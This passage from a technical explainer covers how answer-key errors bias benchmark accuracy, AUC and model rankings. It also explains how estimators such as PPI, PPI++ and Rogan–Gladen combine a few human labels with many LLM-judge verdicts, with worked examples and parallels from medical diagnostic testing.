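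The models that answered "yes" less often gained most from the relabelling. Rankings by precision and recall stayed roughly the same, but the F1 ranking changed substantially. Only 1.4 points separated first place from twelfth in the original scores, but InternVL2.5-78B went from 1.4 points behind InternVL2.5-26B to 2.8 points ahead.

The independence formulas do not fully describe these results. A perfect model that also answered "yes" to every ambiguous question labeled "yes" would have a recall of 90.7% on POPE. InternVL2.5-26B reached 93.5%, so it must have answered "yes" to some questions that were wrongly labeled "yes". The comparison also does not show how much of the reordering came from correcting labels and how much from dropping ambiguous questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) made the same two changes to a test of fact-checking models, and four of the ten models, all with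 similar F1 scores, changed rank.

### The area under the ROC curve

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved a simple result for AUC. Let α be the share of recorded positives that are truly negative (1 − w in the notation above), and β the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive. Then

observed AUC − ½ = (1 − α − β)(true AUC − ½)

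The formula follows from drawing one recorded positive and one recorded negative at random. With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), both labels are right, and the recorded positive scores higher with probability equal to the true AUC. With probability αβ, both labels are wrong, and the recorded positive scores higher with probability 1 − AUC. Otherwise one label is wrong, so both items belong to the same true class, and the recorded positive scores higher with probability one half. Weighting each case by its probability and adding the three gives the formula.

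The result requires that, within each true class, a model assigns the same distribution of numbers to mislabelled items as to correctly labelled ones. All models' AUCs then shrink towards 0.5 by the same factor, so their order stays the same in expectation if α + β is below 1. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, reach the same conclusion about the order. They describe the observed AUC as unbiased in this case, but their derivation shows that it shrinks. They also show that the order can change if label errors depend on the numbers a model assigns.

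The shrinkage can be large even when few labels are wrong. In the rare-class example, α is 0.33 and β is 0, so a true AUC of 0.99 becomes 0.83. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter formula for labels that flip at random with probability q, in which the AUC's distance from one half shrinks by the factor 1 − 2q. This agrees with the general result only when positives and negatives are equally common. With 1% random flips, 2% positives and a true AUC of 0.99, the shorter formula gives an observed AUC of 0.98, but the correct value is 0.83.

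Menon and colleagues found that balanced error, the average of the error rates on positive and negative items, moves towards one half in the same way. It therefore ranks models correctly under these assumptions, even where recall or F1 alone would not.

*SpecLook* (2026) shows how much relabelling can raise an AUC. It tests a system that answers questions about images and gives each answer a reliability score. The AUC measures how well this score separates right answers from wrong ones. A wrong POPE label reverses an answer's mark, and because most answers are right, the answers marked wrong can include more right ones than wrong ones. Of 234 answers marked wrong after a single view of the image, the RePOPE labels changed 137 to correct and removed 41 as ambiguous. With one of the two models tested, the AUC rose from 0.805 to 0.896, so the original labels had reduced its distance from the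 chance level of 0.5 by about a quarter.

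## Combining a few human labels with many machine judgments

Summaries, translations and other open-ended answers have no answer key for a program to check. People can grade a few hundred of them, and a judge model can grade many thousands, though less reliably. To combine the two sets of grades, evaluators treat the human grade as the study variable and the model's grade as the auxiliary variable.

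Suppose a judge marks 10,000 answers from one model and accepts 69% of them as correct. People mark a separate random sample of 200 answers and accept 146, or 73%. The judge also marks these 200 and accepts 143, or 71.5%. The judge's average over the large pool is precise but may be biased. The human average is unbiased if the human verdicts are correct, but has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

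### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It takes three steps:

1. Average the judge's verdicts over the large pool, which gives 69%.
2. In the small sample, subtract the judge's average from the human average. The difference, 73 − 71.5 = 1.5 points, estimates how much the judge understates accuracy.
3. Add the two numbers, which gives 70.5%.

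If ȳ and x̄ are the average human and judge verdicts in the small sample, and x̄_pool is the judge's average in the pool, then

PPI = x̄_pool + (ȳ − x̄) = ȳ + (x̄_pool − x̄)

The second form starts from the human average. The judge's acceptance rate was 2.5 points higher on the small sample than on the pool, which suggests that the sample happens to contain a larger share of good answers. PPI therefore lowers the human average by 2.5 points.

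A full adjustment is too large if the judge's verdicts are only an imperfect guide to the human ones. The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight k:

PPI++ = ȳ + k(x̄_pool − x̄), with k = cov(x, y) / [(1 + n/N) var(x)]

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the number of answers in the pool, and k is the weight. The weight is usually written λ, but k avoids confusion with the reliability ratio. It equals the slope of a regression of human verdicts on judge verdicts, reduced slightly because the pool average is also uncertain. For yes-or-no verdicts, the slope is the share of answers that people accept among those the judge accepts, minus the share they accept among those it rejects. In the sample, people accepted 131 of the 143 answers that the judge accepted and 15 of the 57 that it rejected, so the slope is 0.916 − 0.263 = 0.65, and the reduction brings k to 0.64.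 PPI++ lowers the human average by 1.6 points, to 71.4%.

### The survey estimators behind PPI

Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that, for a mean, PPI is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. PPI++ is the generalized regression estimator, which was also already standard in survey sampling. PPI fixes the slope of the regression estimator derived earlier at 1, while PPI++ fits it to the data.

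The earlier results about slopes therefore carry over. In large samples, an estimate with a fitted slope is never less precise than one from the human labels alone, but an estimate with a fixed slope can be. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for plain PPI to improve on the human labels alone. When people label only a small fraction of the answers, the slope of human on judge verdicts must exceed one half. A judge that flips a coin has a slope of zero. With 200 human labels and a true accuracy of 70%, using its verdicts in plain PPI would raise the standard error from 3.2 to 4.8 points. PPI++ would give them a weight close to zero, which would keep the standard error near 3.2 points.

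Even the coin-flipping judge causes no bias, because PPI treats the judge's verdicts, mistakes included, as the auxiliary variable and uses only the difference between their averages in the sample and the pool. If a judge accepted every answer, both averages would be 100% and the estimate would equal the average of the human labels. A judge that tends to accept wrong answers and reject correct ones can even improve precision, because PPI++ can give its verdicts a negative weight.

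In survey sampling, the population is finite and the mean of the auxiliary variable is usually known exactly. PPI treats the pool as a sample from a larger population, which adds k²var(x)/N to the variance. The survey approach corresponds to estimating accuracy on a particular benchmark, and PPI to estimating accuracy on similar questions in general. Mozer notes that the two variances hardly differ when the pool is much larger than the labelled set.

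### Both sets must come from the same population

The argument that the estimate is unbiased fails if the judge errs differently on the labelled and unlabelled answers. Song and colleagues' first condition for PPI is that both sets come from the same population, which labelling a random selection of answers would guarantee. If annotators pick answers that look interesting or skip long ones, the judge's average error in their sample may not apply to the pool. The human average is then biased too, so using the human labels alone would not solve the problem.

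A change in the judge can have the same effect. Mozer warns that providers often update their language models without notice. If one version marked the labelled answers and a later version marked the pool, the correction is based on the earlier version's errors.

Song and colleagues also warn against "double-dipping", training the prediction model on the same labels later used to correct its predictions. The model then looks more accurate on those labels than it is elsewhere, and the confidence intervals come out too narrow. An evaluator who tries many judge prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the 200 human labels risks a milder version of this mistake. The evaluator can avoid it by choosing the prompt with a separate set of labels.

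### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Another approach comes from medicine. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply their formula to judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity, Se (the share of correct answers it accepts), and specificity, Sp (the share of wrong answers it rejects). If the true accuracy is a, the judge accepts a share

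P = a·Se + (1 − a)(1 − Sp)

Solving for a gives

a = (P + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The denominator, Youden's index J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In the sample of 200, the judge accepted 131 of the 146 correct answers and rejected 42 of the 54 wrong ones, so Se is 0.897, Sp is 0.778 and J is 0.675. The judge's 69% acceptance rate in the pool then implies a true accuracy of 69.3%.

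This correction is also a regression estimator. With the estimated Se and Sp, the equation for P holds exactly in the labelled sample, where x̄ takes the place of P and ȳ the place of a. Subtracting the sample's equation from the pool's leaves x̄_pool − x̄ = J(a − ȳ), and therefore

Rogan–Gladen = ȳ + (x̄_pool − x̄)/J

All the methods are thus regression estimators with different slopes. The earlier formula for the MSE, with the extra term for the pool, gives their large-sample variance:

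variance = [var(y) − 2k·cov(x, y) + k²var(x)]/n + k²var(x)/N

Suppose the true accuracy is 70% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The judge accepts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of answers, so var(y) is 0.21, var(x) is 0.214 and the covariance is 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.69) = 0.147. With 200 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, the results are as follows.

| Method | Slope k | Standard error (points) | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
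|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.2 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.67 | 2.4 | about 380 |
| PPI | 1 | 2.6 | about 310 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 3.4 | about 180 |

The judge nearly doubles the value of the human labels under PPI++, but under Rogan–Gladen it makes the estimate slightly worse than it would be without a judge.

The order of the last three rows holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the Rogan–Gladen estimator has a larger large-sample variance than PPI for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. The best slope is a difference between two shares, so it cannot exceed 1, the slope PPI uses. The Rogan–Gladen slope, 1/J, is greater than 1 for these judges, so it overshoots the best slope by more than PPI does. The gap is widest for poor judges. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6,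 the Rogan–Gladen slope is 5, and in simulations by Chen and colleagues the estimator's confidence intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

They also proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than PPI++ unless it makes further assumptions. There is more room to improve on PPI++ when judges give ratings. If the gap in quality between ratings of 2 and 3 is much larger than the gap between 1 and 2, a straight line fits badly, and estimating the average human score separately for each rating gives narrower intervals.

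### When the share of correct answers differs

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage if the labelled answers have a different mix of correct and incorrect answers from the new ones. Suppose the 200 human labels come from an older set of answers, only 50% of which are correct, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.9 and 0.8. The judge accepts 55% of the older answers and 69% of the new ones. PPI then subtracts 5 points from 69% and gives an average estimate of 64%. PPI++ is even further off, at about 60%, because it stays closer to the old human average. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.69 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 70%, the true accuracy.

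PPI fails in this case because the judge's average error depends on the share of correct answers. The judge understates accuracy by 1 point when 70% of answers are correct and overstates it by 5 points when half are. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen needs only the two error rates to stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this with real judge verdicts on a pool of answers, about 51% of them correct. As the share of correct answers in the labelled set varied from 30% to 70%, the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.7 points. The paper's own method, which learns to predict human scores from judge scores, had a bias of −14 points at one end of that range and +14 at the other.

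This makes the correction useful for rare outcomes, where a random sample would contain few positive cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often items in different reviews of the same scientific paper are similar. The judge, GPT-5.4, had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs with known labels, 70 of them similar. It then classified 65,704 pairs. A specificity of 0.968 means the judge would call 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were, so the study set any estimate below that level to zero.

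That study had no labelled pairs between two human reviewers, so its analysis had to rely on the assumption that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs. This assumption is often doubtful. A judge that rejects 80% of obviously wrong answers may reject far fewer of the subtle mistakes that a stronger model makes. Moving to the stronger model would then change the judge's specificity as well as the share of correct answers.

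### How good the judge has to be

Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". This is a large-sample result. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, studied what happens when human labels are scarce, which is when evaluators need a judge most. PPI++ then has the same weakness as the survey regression estimator, because the error in its fitted slope can cost more than the judge saves. For n human labels, normally distributed data and a very large pool, PPI++ has a smaller variance than the human labels alone only if

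|correlation between human and judge scores| > 1/√(n − 2)

The correlation has to exceed 0.24 with 20 labels, 0.14 with 50 and 0.07 with 200. The judge in the table has a correlation of 0.69, well above all three.

Reusing the labels can also bias the estimate slightly when the data are not normal. Cross-fitting removes this bias by splitting the labels in half, using the slope from each half to adjust the other, and averaging the two results. However, it raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.35 for 20 labels.

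The normal formula is only a rough guide to other data. On a dataset of protein structure predictions with a correlation of 0.81, it implies that PPI++ helps with at least 4 labels, or at least 8 with cross-fitting. Mani and colleagues found that it needed about 10 labels to help, or about 20 with cross-fitting. With 20 labels and no cross-fitting, the PPI++ intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than intervals from human labels alone. The standard variance formula subtracts a nonnegative term for the judge's contribution, so the calculated precision always improves, even when the judge has made the estimate worse.

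Rogan–Gladen needs a much better judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when it beats human labels alone, given unlimited judged answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85. At 0.9, the method helps only if the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

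Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 10% of the votes as human labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The comparison does not include human labels alone, but the usual formula gives a width of about 23 to 26 points for the 41 to 49 votes available. The judges therefore seem to have added no precision. Their values of J were only 0.14 to 0.46, perhaps partly because votes between two good answers reflect taste, which limits how well any judge can predict them.

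Choosing carefully which answers to label can also improve precision. Mozer recommends the survey rule of sampling more heavily where the prediction errors vary most. In the table's example, people would label about 80 answers that the judge rejected and 120 that it accepted, instead of the 62 and 138 that a random sample would contain on average. This would reduce the standard error by only about 2%, but the gain is larger when the judge's reliability varies widely between kinds of answer.

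### When the human labels are wrong

PPI uses the human labels to correct the judge, so errors in those labels carry over into its estimate. Suppose people rate answers from 0 to 100, and their errors average zero and are unrelated to everything else. The estimate remains unbiased, but its variance rises by σ_u²/n, where σ_u² is the variance of the human errors and n is the number of human ratings. With 200 ratings and a standard deviation of 20 points in the errors, this adds 2 to the variance and raises a standard error of 2 points to 2.4. Having the judge score more answers does not reduce the added variance, because it depends only on the human ratings.

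Yes-or-no labels cannot have classical errors, but their errors can still cancel out in the average. If people wrongly reject 3% of correct answers and wrongly accept 7% of wrong ones, then at a true accuracy of 70% each kind of mistake affects 2.1% of all answers, so the human average stays at 70%. The errors still weaken the relationship between human and judge verdicts, and the standard error of PPI in the worked example rises from 2.6 to 2.9 points.

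Usually the mistakes do not balance. If people reverse 5% of all verdicts at random, the expected human average is 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 30 = 68%. The judge still accepts 69%, so the average PPI estimate is

69 + (68 − 69) = 68%

The judge's average cancels out of the estimate, but the error in the human labels remains in full. Neither more judge-marked answers nor more human labels of the same quality would reduce the resulting 2-point bias. Combined with a standard error of 2.9 points, it gives a typical error of 3.5 points. Using 200 correct human labels and no judge would be more accurate, with a typical error of 3.2 points.

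If the judge makes the same mistakes as the human annotators, the two agree more often and the standard error falls, but the bias is still 2 points. Close agreement can therefore make the result look more reliable than it is.

Wrong human labels also make the Rogan–Gladen correction less reliable when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the pool. If 5% of the labels in the older set are reversed, where half the answers are correct, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 0.865 instead of 0.9 and its specificity 0.765 instead of 0.8. The correction would then turn 69% into 72.2%, which is 2.2 points too high. The same rate of human error lowers the estimate by 2 points when the labelled answers match the pool.

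Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address this problem by having an expert review some of the human labels. Their method applies the correction twice. In its simplest form, with a random subset for the expert, the estimate is

judge's average in the pool + average of (human − judge) in the labelled sample + average of (expert − human) in the expert's subset

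In the example with reversed labels, the three terms average 69, −1 and +2, for a total of 70%. The last term removes the bias but adds variance. If the expert reviews 100 of the 200 labels, the typical error falls from 3.5 to 3.0 points. If the expert reviews only 50, it rises to 3.8, because 50 reviews are too few to estimate the human error precisely. Using the 100 expert labels in ordinary PPI and discarding the other human labels would give a typical error of 3.6 points, so the imperfect labels are still worth keeping.

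The full method of Chew and Williams also fits a model that predicts the expert's verdict from the human and judge verdicts, and it can give some answers a higher chance of review than others. In simulations and on Wikipedia comments labeled by crowdworkers, it reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert labels, provided the human labels carried useful information.

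Evaluators commonly ask an expert to settle only the cases where annotators disagree. This does not remove the bias from mistakes that the annotators share. Chew and Williams therefore require every labelled answer to have some known chance of expert review, even if the annotators agree. They also have to assume that the expert is right, or define the true label as the expert's verdict. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) does not need an error-free expert. It uses several annotations per item, any of which may be wrong, but it relies on assumptions about those annotations that random sampling cannot guarantee.

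### Comparing two models

Judges can err differently on different models, for instance because one model writes more persuasively. Suppose models A and B are both 70% accurate. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, whose mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge accepts 69% of A's answers and 75% of B's.

An evaluator might pool the human labels of both models to estimate one correction. With equal numbers of labels, the average correction is halfway between +1 for A and −5 for B, or −2 points. The estimates become 67% for A and 73% for B. Both models received the same correction, so the false gap of 6 points is unchanged. Mozer derives the general result for experiments with two groups. If δ₀ and δ₁ are the average differences between the true and predicted scores in the two groups, then

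bias of the estimated gap (group 1 minus group 0) = δ₀ − δ₁

Neither n nor N appears in this formula, so collecting more labels of either kind does not help, but correcting each model's score with its own labels does. That correction adds 1 point to A's score and subtracts 5 from B's, which gives 70% for both.

Applying one Rogan–Gladen correction to both models can be worse than making no correction, because it divides the false gap between them by J. Using A's error rates for both models would put B's estimated accuracy at (0.75 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 78.6% and widen the gap from 6 to 8.6 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ has the same problem. When PPI++ estimates one model's accuracy from another model's labels, the only slope that removes the bias under constant error rates is 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen.

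Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Separate corrections for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53, too wide to be useful.

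PPI++ with separate labels got the sign right but estimated a lead of 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 also missed the true value. An unrepresentative set of labelled answers may explain the error, since PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels when the judge is this poor.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. Using a shared correction can still mislead when the check finds no significant difference. On mathematics questions, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, which did not differ significantly. Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

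If people mark both models' answers to the same questions, PPI can estimate the gap between their scores directly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) does this for machine translation. For each text, it uses the difference between the two systems' human scores as the study variable and the difference between their automatic scores as the auxiliary variable. This corrects for a judge that favours one system, because it uses both systems' labels on each text.

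With a large pool, the share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between the human and judge score differences between two systems. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half the labels, and one of 0.3 only 9%. Because some texts are harder to translate than others, a judge's scores can correlate strongly with human scores for each system separately, even when its score differences between systems correlate weakly with the human differences. Gao and colleagues therefore propose ranking automatic metrics by how many human labels they save, averaged over all pairs of systems.

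## How correlated errors change the bias

The earlier accuracy formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to model errors. If the answer key and the model tend to be wrong on the same items, the bias can shrink, vanish or change sign. A short identity covers all these cases.

### An identity without the independence assumption

On a correctly labelled item, the model earns the same mark from the recorded label as from the true one. Observed and true accuracy can therefore differ only because of the mislabelled items. On each of these, one of three things happens:

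- The model gives the true answer. It deserves a mark but doesn't get one.
- The model gives the recorded wrong answer. It gets a mark it doesn't deserve.
- The model gives some other wrong answer. It neither deserves nor gets a mark.

The recovery rate, c, is the share of mislabelled items on which the model gives the true answer. The shared-error rate, s, is the share on which it gives the recorded wrong answer. Mislabelled items make up a share η of the benchmark, so

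ã − a = η(s − c)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. On those 50 items, a model gives the true answer 20 times, the wrong answer recorded as the label 25 times and another wrong answer 5 times. It loses 20 marks and gains 25, so its score is 0.5 percentage points too high. The identity gives the same result, 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.005.

In the special case where the model's errors are independent of the label errors, the model is as accurate on mislabelled items as elsewhere, so c = a. Its wrong answers match the wrong labels with the coincidence probability κ, so s = κ(1 − a). Substituting these values gives κη(1 − a) − ηa, the bias derived earlier.

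Since s + c cannot exceed 1, the bias always lies between −η and +η. In one of Foody's simulations, a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% was scored against reference labels, 10% of which were wrong. It appeared 74% accurate when the errors were independent, and 90% accurate when the classifier repeated every label error. Foody also scored a classifier no better than a coin toss against labels with 30% errors, all of which the classifier repeated. By the identity, that classifier would appear 80% accurate.

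A score can be too low even when model and label errors are positively correlated. The correlation is positive when c, the model's accuracy on mislabelled items, is below its overall accuracy a. The score is too high only if c is also below s, the share of mislabelled items on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the label. With two classes, s is 1 − c, so the score stays too low until the model gets more than half of the mislabelled items wrong. For example, suppose a model with 90% true accuracy takes a two-class test with 5% wrong labels. If the errors are independent, it scores 86%. If it answers only 70% of the mislabelled items correctly, it scores 88%, which is closer to its true accuracy but still too low.

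### How a comparison can reverse

Applying the identity to two models and subtracting gives

ã_A − ã_B = (a_A − a_B) + η[(s_A − c_A) − (s_B − c_B)]

If s − c is the same for both models, the observed gap equals the true gap, however many labels are wrong. The observed gap is biased when one model repeats the key's errors and the other does not.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items and 6% of its labels are wrong. Model A is right on 92% of the correctly labelled items, with s = 0.60 and c = 0.25. Model B is right on 91.5% of them, with s = 0.15 and c = 0.70.

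| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 9,400 correctly labelled items | 8,648 | 8,601 |
| Recorded wrong answers on the 600 mislabelled items | 360 | 90 |
| True answers on the 600 mislabelled items | 150 | 420 |
| Observed accuracy | 90.1% | 86.9% |
| True accuracy | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Model A appears 3.2 points ahead but is actually 2.2 points behind. The two models are nearly equal on the correctly labelled items, so the mislabelled 6% determine both the apparent order and the true one. Correcting the scores with the independence formula would widen A's false lead to 3.4 points, because on a four-option test the formula divides the gap by 0.92.

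Label errors can distort the gap between two models by at most 2η, which happens if one model repeats every wrong label and the other always gives the true answer. With 6% wrong labels, an evaluator who knows nothing about s and c can therefore trust the order only if the lead exceeds 12 points. Real models are unlikely to differ this much in how often they repeat wrong labels, but the difference can still be large. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that rates answers, often to train other models) agreed with detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

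Randomly flipping labels is a poor test for correlated errors. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety and cultural sensitivity in different countries, reports 1,000 simulations in which its judge's labels were flipped at random, at rates based on observed disagreement. The model rankings remained stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.98. But random flips are unrelated to the models' own errors, and label errors like these usually preserve the ranking. The paper notes that the simulations do not rule out systematic bias.

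### Item difficulty as a common cause

Label errors and model errors can be correlated even if the model has never seen the labels, because people and models both make more mistakes on hard items. Suppose that 80% of the items in a two-class benchmark are easy and 20% are hard. Annotators mislabel 1% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones, and the model gets 2% of the easy items and 35% of the hard ones wrong. Within each group, the two kinds of error are independent.

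Overall, 5.8% of the labels are wrong, mostly on hard items. The model's true accuracy is 91.4%, but it is only 70% accurate on the mislabelled items. Its observed accuracy is 89.1%, whereas the independence formula predicts 86.6%. Label errors therefore lower the score by 2.3 points, about half the predicted 4.8, because they fall mostly on items the model is more likely to get wrong.

Difficulty of this kind can make a two-class score too high only if the items in some group are misleading, so that the model gets most of them wrong. If the model erred on 70% of the hard items instead of 35%, its true accuracy would be 84.4%. It would then match 61% of the wrong labels and score 85.6%, slightly above its true accuracy. With more than two options, a tempting wrong answer also makes the wrong answers of annotators and models match more often, because both tend to choose it when they err.

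*Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021) describes annotators in a similar way. In its two-class model, the chance of a labelling error rises with difficulty and approaches 50% at the boundary between the classes. In one simulation, 24% of the labels were wrong, and the errors clustered around that boundary. Such noise is "harmless" in the sense that a classifier trained on these labels can be as accurate as one trained on true labels, but the labels can still distort a test score.

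*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which tests a text classifier called Laya, provides some evidence that label errors and model errors have a common cause. A second, independent labeller disagreed with the recorded labels on 37 of 1,065 test items. Laya's answers differed from the recorded labels on 39.9% of those 37 items, but on only 12.2% of the others. Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because a correct answer counts as an error wherever the recorded label is wrong. Only 11% of Laya's errors were on the 37 disputed items.

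Training can add to the overlap. Laya's test labels came from the same source as its training labels, which *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns about. If one process labels a whole dataset, the test set contains the same systematic errors as the training set. High test accuracy may then partly reflect how well the model has learned those errors.

When a language model supplies the labels, any errors it shares with other language models enter the labels. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Across 105 pairs of models, the models' average errors on each item had a mean correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme items. Errors were not distinguishably more alike in pairs from the same family than in other pairs.

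These correlations could come from similar training text, the items themselves, or errors in the answer key. Key errors could contribute because a wrong value shifts every model's measured error in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's values as possible errors, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%, so the key was not the main cause.

Annotators and models may also work from the same incomplete evidence. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of systems that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the model received. If a lesion does not show on an X-ray, both the person and the model will miss it, even if the person never sees the model's output.

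In human cadavers, a single digital X-ray showed only 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed. One commercial system detected 92.3% of the lesions that readers had found on the same X-rays, but in another study it detected 47.9% of the lesions visible on three-dimensional scans. The two studies also differed in their patients and sample sizes, so the different reference standards may explain only part of the gap.

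### Numerical labels and the contrast with surveys

For numerical labels, the observed squared error is again e² − 2eu + u², where e is the error in the prediction and u the error in the label. When the two are correlated, the middle term no longer averages zero. If the label errors average zero, then

observed mean squared error = true mean squared error + σ_u² − 2cov(e, u)

The observed error is smaller than the true one if the covariance between the model's errors and the label errors exceeds half of σ_u², the variance of the label errors. A modest correlation is enough when the labels are fairly accurate. Suppose model A's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2, while the label errors have a standard deviation of 1. A's true mean squared error is 4. A correlation above 0.25 brings the observed error below 4, and a correlation of 0.6 brings it down to 2.6.

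Suppose model B has a true mean squared error of 3 and its errors are unrelated to the label errors. Its observed error is 4, so it appears much worse than A even though it is better. Correlated errors also remove the floor of σ_u² on observed error. A model that reproduced every recorded value exactly would have an observed error of zero but a true error of σ_u².

Correlated errors are less harmful in survey means because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its terms are correlated. If the errors average zero, a correlation between them mainly changes the variance, as it did for the ratio estimator, and a larger sample usually reduces that variance.

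Benchmark scores compare two quantities that both contain errors. Squared error includes the product of the two errors, and accuracy counts how often two answers match. Both averages therefore depend on how the errors are related, and adding more items of the same kind does not remove the effect. Regression slopes also contain products, so correlated errors could create a false slope in the earlier examples.

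### Medical tests with an imperfect reference

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they usually evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. The older test, called the reference, serves as the answer key. The new test's apparent sensitivity is the share of reference-positive patients it detects, rather than the share of infected patients.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a new typhoid test is compared with blood culture as the reference. Culture finds half of typhoid infections and never gives a false positive. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and true specificity of 90%, and 20% of the patients are infected. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients would test positive on the new test.

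| | Infected, culture positive (100) | Infected, culture negative (100) | Not infected (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Correlation of 0.4 among the infected | 96 | 64 | 80 |

In both rows the new test detects 160 of the 200 infected patients, so its true sensitivity is 80%. With correlated errors, culture also detects 16 more of those 160 patients, which raises the new test's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 96%. The correlation is large for this example, where the maximum possible is 0.5.

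The same correlated errors that make one score much too high still leave the test's apparent overall accuracy too low. The culture mislabels 100 patients, so η is 10%. The new test repeats 36 of these errors and labels the other 64 patients correctly. By the identity, its apparent accuracy is 2.8 points below the true 88%.

Storey and colleagues also tried a combined reference, which counts patients as infected if they have a fever and are positive on either culture or a second test. With this reference, the correlation with culture raised the apparent sensitivity only from 52.5% to 53.2%. Both figures are far below the true 80% because the combined reference counts many uninfected patients as infected.

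The direction of the bias can also depend on how common the disease is. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, considered a test and a reference that both have 80% sensitivity and specificity, with moderately correlated errors. The test's apparent sensitivity was too low for rare diseases and too high for common ones. With a correlation of 0.4 among both the ill and the healthy, it would be 63% if 10% of the patients were ill and 87% if 90% were. When the disease is rare, most of the reference's positives are false, and the test is still negative for about half of those, which lowers its apparent sensitivity.

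*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two standard corrections that use the reference's known error rates. The better one, by Staquet and colleagues, worked well in most simulations with independent errors. When the errors were correlated, both performed poorly unless the covariance was close to zero.

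In one of their settings, sensitivity and specificity are both 80% for the new test and both 90% for the reference, and the covariance between the tests' errors is 0.05. The new test appears 84% accurate. Reversing the two-class accuracy formula corrects as if this score were too low, raising it to 92.5%, even further from the true 80%. If 30% of the patients are ill, Staquet's method gives the new test an impossible sensitivity of 101%.

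Latent class models, which infer the truth from the pattern of results on several tests, have the same weakness if they assume that the tests' errors are independent. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, the models' bias grew as the dependence between the tests increased.

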